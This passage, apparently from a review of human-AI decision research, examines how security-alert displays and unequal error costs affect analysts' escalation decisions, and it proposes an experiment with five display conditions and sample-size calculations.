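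No published experiment seems to have shown analysts the expected loss of each choice. For the login alert at a 10:1 cost ratio, that display would read "closing: 3.0; escalating: 0.7". The analyst would not have to do the arithmetic or get past the awkwardness of escalating something that is probably harmless. But the display would only be as good as the probability and costs used to calculate it, and people might ignore it as they ignored the road-salting advice.

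### The planned study with analysts

Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study to test their interface on people but left it for future work, citing limited resources and ethics review requirements. The 40 participants would be 25 graduate students in cybersecurity or related fields and 15 industry practitioners. After a short introduction, each would judge the same alerts with all three interfaces, in an order that varied by participant. The alerts would be reshuffled for each interface, and participants would not learn whether they had been right.

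The researchers would record every decision and how long it took, and participants could also rate their confidence. The main analysis would compare the baseline with the aligned interface on misses, false alarms and cost-weighted loss, counting each miss as ten false alarms.

The study could show whether people follow the recommendation when an alert is probably harmless, as the simulation assumes. It could also test the assumption about raw probabilities. The 70% rule would be wrong, for example, if participants with the misaligned interface escalated most alerts scored at 40%. Withholding feedback makes sense because real analysts seldom get any. Because each participant would use every interface, differences in skill would affect the results less than they would with separate groups.

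If participants did better with the aligned interface, it would be hard to tell why, because that interface adds a calibrated probability, a label and a recommendation together. Participants would also see each alert three times, so someone who started with the aligned interface might remember its recommendations and escalate the same alerts later without it. That would make the difference between the interfaces look smaller than it is.

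The protocol doesn't specify whether participants would be told that a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, or be paid accordingly. Without either, those using the baseline might try to be right as often as possible, and would then score worse under the 10:1 weighting because they were pursuing a different goal. The aligned interface could beat the baseline just by revealing the researchers' goal, which a sentence in the instructions might also have done.

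## What has not been tested, and what experiment would test it?

Researchers often don't tell participants how bad each kind of error is, which makes results hard to compare. We also don't know whether the display that works best when both errors are equally bad still works best when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

### When can a researcher call a decision biased?

Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call people's decisions biased only if the participants had enough information to find the best choice. For a security alert, participants need to know their choices, how many points each choice earns if the alert is an attack or harmless, and how likely an attack is, given what the screen shows. If the screen doesn't show a sound probability, participants need the base rate and the machine's error rates to work it out. The researcher can use the same information to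 calculate the highest average score participants could achieve, which is usually below a perfect score.

The paper uses an invented experiment on booking flights to illustrate the problem. Participants see an AI's prediction of whether a flight will be delayed, along with its confidence. They lose $0.50 for each wrong choice, but nobody tells them how common delays are. The imaginary researchers find that explanations make people follow more wrong predictions, and call this over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues object that participants could not have worked out the best choice, partly because it was unclear what the confidence figure referred to.

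The same ambiguity could mislead an analyst. Suppose an AI marks 100 alerts "90% confident" and is right on 90 of them. It calls 80 benign and is right on 78, and it calls 20 malicious and is right on 12. If a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm, an analyst who reads "benign, 90%" as a 10% chance of attack should escalate. But only 2.5% of the benign verdicts are wrong, so the display would lead the analyst to escalate alerts that are better closed.

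Hullman and colleagues list four errors that could lead an analyst to wrongly close the 30% login alert, even with a clear display: starting from the wrong base rate, misreading the display, combining the evidence badly, and choosing badly despite having the right probability in mind. Misunderstanding the task could contribute to any of them. Asking the analyst for a probability as well as a decision would help distinguish these errors. An analyst who answers "30%" and closes the alert has not given enough weight to the harm of a miss, while one who answers "5%" has misjudged the probability.

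Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their standard applied to 39 of them, and 10 met it, three only in some conditions. Another four reported too little detail to judge. Only seven studies clearly scored decisions by the same rule they used to pay participants, and 14 paid everyone a flat amount.

The exact share depends on judgment. Hullman's blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) gives an earlier count of 6 out of 35. The post mentions resistance to the approach and some researchers' belief that leaving out payoffs makes an experiment more realistic. Hullman answers that people in an experiment don't have the goals they would have in real life, so vague instructions only add a new source of variation.

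A reader who studies sudden deterioration in hospital patients pointed out that if early treatment prevents a predicted crisis, researchers can't tell whether the warning was right. Staff can respond with anything from giving fluids to calling a resuscitation team. The same problem arises when security teams block suspicious traffic before it does anything.

The standard limits claims about bias, but a randomised experiment that doesn't meet it can still show that a display changed people's decisions. An experiment can meet the standard and still reveal little about decisions where misses are worse than false alarms. For example, a payoff of "one point for every correct answer" is clear enough to meet it, but treats both errors as equally bad.

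*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed how 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions paid online workers. Of the 88 papers that described the payment, 41 mentioned only a fixed sum. Only 12 of the 97 discussed how pay might have affected the results. The review covers work up to November 2023, so it cannot show whether practice has since improved. At least one newer experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), used a payment rule that rewards honest probabilities, both before and after AI advice. Participants judged whether people in photos were over 21, so it does not show whether they would act on a small chance of something costly.

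### What the main experiments varied

The table compares the main experiments on five features. An empty cell means that the experiment lacked the feature.

| Experiment | Display varied | Unequal costs stated | Cost ratio varied | Professionals | Realistic base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joslyn and LeClerc, road salting | yes | 5:1 | | | plausible for winter nights |
| Mu and colleagues, storm warnings | yes | up to 2.6:1 | yes, over a narrow range | | |
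| Ugarov and colleagues, gremlins | only the hint's error rates | 3:1 | | | |
| Bustamante and Bliss, engine alarms | yes | 6:1 | | | |
| Du and colleagues, drones | yes | miss slightly cheaper | | | |
| Zirk and colleagues, graded alarms | yes | | | | |
| Bernstein and colleagues, chest X-rays | yes | | | yes | |
| Dreyfuss and Hoong, loans | yes | | | yes | real past applications |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues, fraud | yes | used in scoring, 3.75:1 on average | only in the analysis | yes, three people | yes |
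| Bono, phishing | yes | 4:1 | | yes | nearly (20%, compared with 12% in Microsoft's sample) |

Almost no studies have tested whether the effect of a display changes with the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. Mu and colleagues changed the possible storm damage from round to round, but only within a narrow range. Amarasinghe and colleagues varied the cost of a missed fraud only when they rescored decisions that analysts had already made, so their results can't show how analysts would have responded to different costs. Bartlett and McCarley changed the payoffs in a baggage task, but they compared types of machine error, not displays.

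Two other papers come close to filling this gap. In a case study in *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, but the expert's response to those costs appears to be an assumption of the model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), language models are told that a miss is 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as costly as a false alarm and that correct decisions cost nothing, which gives decision thresholds of 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Researchers could give people almost the same instructions.

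### Questions with partial answers

Many experiments last a single session, while analysts use the same display for months. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the algorithm. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes longer studies by Kahr and colleagues, including a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time although they knew it was imperfect. These studies of repeated use focused on trust and reliance, not on the cost of misses.

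Wang and Baiocchi divide the total effect of an aid into an immediate effect, on first use, and a habituation effect, the change caused by having used it before. Suppose a new display prevents 8 misses per 100 attacks, but habituation brings back 6 of them. A trial that only compares long-term users with people who never had the display would show a benefit of 2, and its results would not distinguish a weak display from a good one that people had stopped noticing. They also define a "skilling" effect, which is how much better or worse people perform without the aid after using it for a while than if they had never had it.

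One proposed experiment would measure all of these effects by introducing the aid to some people at different times, withdrawing it from others at different times, and keeping two more groups that always or never have it. Randomly switching the aid on and off for each case would be simpler, but habits formed with the aid would carry over to cases without it and bias the comparison.

Analysts also seldom learn what became of the alerts they closed, so when they close one on an AI's advice, they rarely see the errors that would lower their trust in it. This could matter because *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that when an AI was overconfident, people's general trust changed more after its errors than after its correct answers (estimated learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) compared games with delayed feedback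 in which players did and did not see AI advisers' confidence. Even late feedback is more than analysts usually get, so neither experiment reproduces their situation.

Besides escalating or closing an alert, real analysts can also delay an investigation or escalate only part of a case, as Chowdhury and Tanvir acknowledge. Suppose a miss costs 10, a false alarm costs 1, and a check that always gives the right answer costs 0.3. For the login alert with a 30% chance of attack, checking costs 0.3, escalating costs 0.7 on average and closing costs 3.0. Checking is the best choice when the chance of attack is between 3% and 70%, with closing better below that range and escalating better above it. A display built around a single 9.1% threshold would therefore give poor advice whenever a low-cost check is available.

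Some recent experiments do offer other choices:

- In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), 12 security analysts and 12 students sorted alerts into real threats, benign anomalies and false positives, with four kinds of explanation. The main measure was accuracy, and two of the three answers amount to calling the alert harmless.
- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who were checking facts could accept an AI's verdict or do more research. The AI's certainty varied.
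- *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people withheld an answer much less often when AI advice was available, and that money at stake did not change this. Analysts might similarly neglect a "check further" button.

No experiment seems to have varied the display and offered a third choice at a stated price while penalizing misses more than false alarms.

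Language models also express confidence in words. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a study of how such phrases affect reliance and trust, "I'm Not Sure, But...". It is unclear whether anyone has tested these phrases with unequal error costs. "I'm not certain, but this looks benign" might describe a 2% or a 20% chance of attack, and those call for opposite decisions when a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm.

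### Why experiments seldom use rare threats

Base rates have received more attention than cost ratios. Von Felten and colleagues studied how class imbalance affects reliance on AI, and Sawyer and Hancock tested phishing at a 1% rate. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more targets as targets became rarer, and in one study they missed an average of 51.1% when targets made up 10% of cases. But researchers often use balanced sets. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), for instance, people trained on 50 images of one type of blood cell and 50 of other types.

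Attack rates can be far lower than any of these figures. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large security operation, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. The paper also found that only 9 of 87 core studies of AI alert screening had evidence from real operations.

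The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each arm of an experiment needs about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

threats, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. For a fall from 30% to 20%, n is about 293. Harmless cases can't contribute, because nobody can miss a threat that isn't there. At a 1% base rate, each arm therefore needs about 29,300 alerts, or more than 1,100 hours of work at the pace of the phishing trial's control arm. At 0.01%, it needs 2.9 million.

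That calculation treats every decision as independent. But a careless analyst tends to miss several attacks, so ten decisions by one person provide less information than ten decisions by different people. If each analyst sees m attacks and the correlation between one person's decisions is ρ, the required number of attacks is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten attacks per analyst and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9, which raises the total to about 557 attacks and 55,700 alerts per arm.

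Researchers can use fewer alerts by making attacks more common. At a 20% base rate, 293 attacks require only 1,465 alerts, but attacks may then be easier to notice. Planting one AI miss per analyst, as Bono did, also saves time. But with about 54 analysts per arm, such a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is very large, such as a rise in the miss rate from 17% to 41%, and differences between two sensible displays are probably smaller.

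### A proposed experiment

A suitable experiment would give professional analysts realistic alerts, with logs they could inspect, and randomly assign each analyst to one of five displays:

1. no AI output
2. a verdict, "malicious" or "benign", with the usual 50% cut-off
3. a calibrated probability of an attack
4. a message that the probability is above or below the escalation threshold
5. the probability and the expected loss of each choice, such as "closing: 3.0; escalating: 0.7"

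Each analyst would judge 240 alerts on a day when misses and false alarms cost the same, and 240 similar alerts on a day when a miss costs ten times as much, with the days in random order. Everyone would know the costs and the 5% base rate, so the last display could not do better just by revealing the researchers' goal. Before starting, analysts would see scored examples with their outcomes. This step could follow *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), in which 577 people saw an AI make errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of ten tasks and then bid to use it. The average bid was $0.27 at the 10% error rate, $0.24 at 30% and $0.21 at 50%.

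Each set of 240 alerts could have the following make-up:

| AI's probability of attack | Alerts | Real attacks | Best choice at 1:1, from the score alone | Best choice at 10:1, from the score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 2 | close | close |
| 20% | 35 | 7 | close | escalate |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | escalate | escalate |

With the 50% cut-off, the AI labels nine attacks "benign" and two harmless alerts "malicious", so the set contains both kinds of error while the probabilities stay accurate. The errors should be ones that a real detector has made, unlike the planted ones in the phishing trial.

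An analyst who follows the verdicts loses 92 points per set when a miss is penalized 10 times as heavily as a false alarm, while one who follows the probabilities loses 50. When the penalties are equal, both analysts make the same 11 errors. An experiment that used only equal penalties could easily fail to detect the advantage of showing probabilities.

To keep the incentives similar, analysts would lose 10 points for a miss and 1 for a false alarm on the 10:1 day, and 5.5 points for either error on the other day. Because the two penalties add up to 11 on both days, an analyst whose threshold was wrong by a given amount would lose the same number of extra points on average at both ratios, if scores were evenly spread. Pay would fall by a fixed sum for every point lost, with no ranking and no bonus for speed.

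The main outcome would be cost-weighted loss. The experiment would also report misses and false alarms separately so that readers could apply other cost ratios. After one in ten decisions, chosen at random, analysts would state the probability of an attack, under a payment rule that rewards honest answers. Their answers would help show whether mistakes came from wrong beliefs or from ignoring the costs.

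The experiment would need about 59 analysts per display, or 295 in all, to detect a drop in the miss rate from 30% to 20% on the nine attacks that the AI calls benign. This assumes a correlation of 0.1 between one person's decisions. The total is less than twice the size of the phishing trial. Each analyst would work for eight hours, at a minute per alert. Testing whether the difference between two displays changes with the cost ratio could require more analysts, and a pilot study could estimate how many.

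A 5% base rate is still 500 times the rate in the security operation that Ndichu and colleagues cite. The most promising displays would therefore need a second test in real queues over several weeks, with the staggered starts and withdrawals that Wang and Baiocchi propose. Researchers could slip known attacks into the queue, as others have done with mammograms. They could also investigate a random sample of closed alerts and tell only some analysts the results, to measure the effect of getting no feedback.

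### How the results would settle the question

| Position | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| A sound probability is enough | Analysts with probabilities lose fewer points at 10:1 than those with verdicts, and adding expected losses makes no further difference |
| The display should include the costs | At 10:1, analysts who see expected losses escalate more of the 20% alerts and lose fewer points than those who see only probabilities |
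| Simple messages work better | Analysts with the above-or-below message have the lowest loss at both ratios |
| Stating the payoffs matters more than the display | All groups escalate more at 10:1, and their losses are similar |
| The AI should decide alone | Following the score automatically loses fewer points than any group of analysts |

Researchers could conclude that two displays perform equally well only if they ruled out differences large enough to matter. When a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, raising the miss rate by ten percentage points among the nine attacks that the AI calls benign adds 9 points to the average loss. If the confidence interval included a difference that large, the study would not establish whether the displays perform equally well.

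Comparing decisions made with AI verdicts to decisions made without AI output would also help explain why the analysts in Bono's study accepted so many wrong "not malicious" verdicts. If verdicts increase misses when both errors cost the same, but not when a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, analysts probably defer less to the AI when misses cost more. If verdicts increase misses just as much at the 10:1 ratio, raising the cost of a miss is not enough to protect analysts from a wrong "not malicious" verdict.
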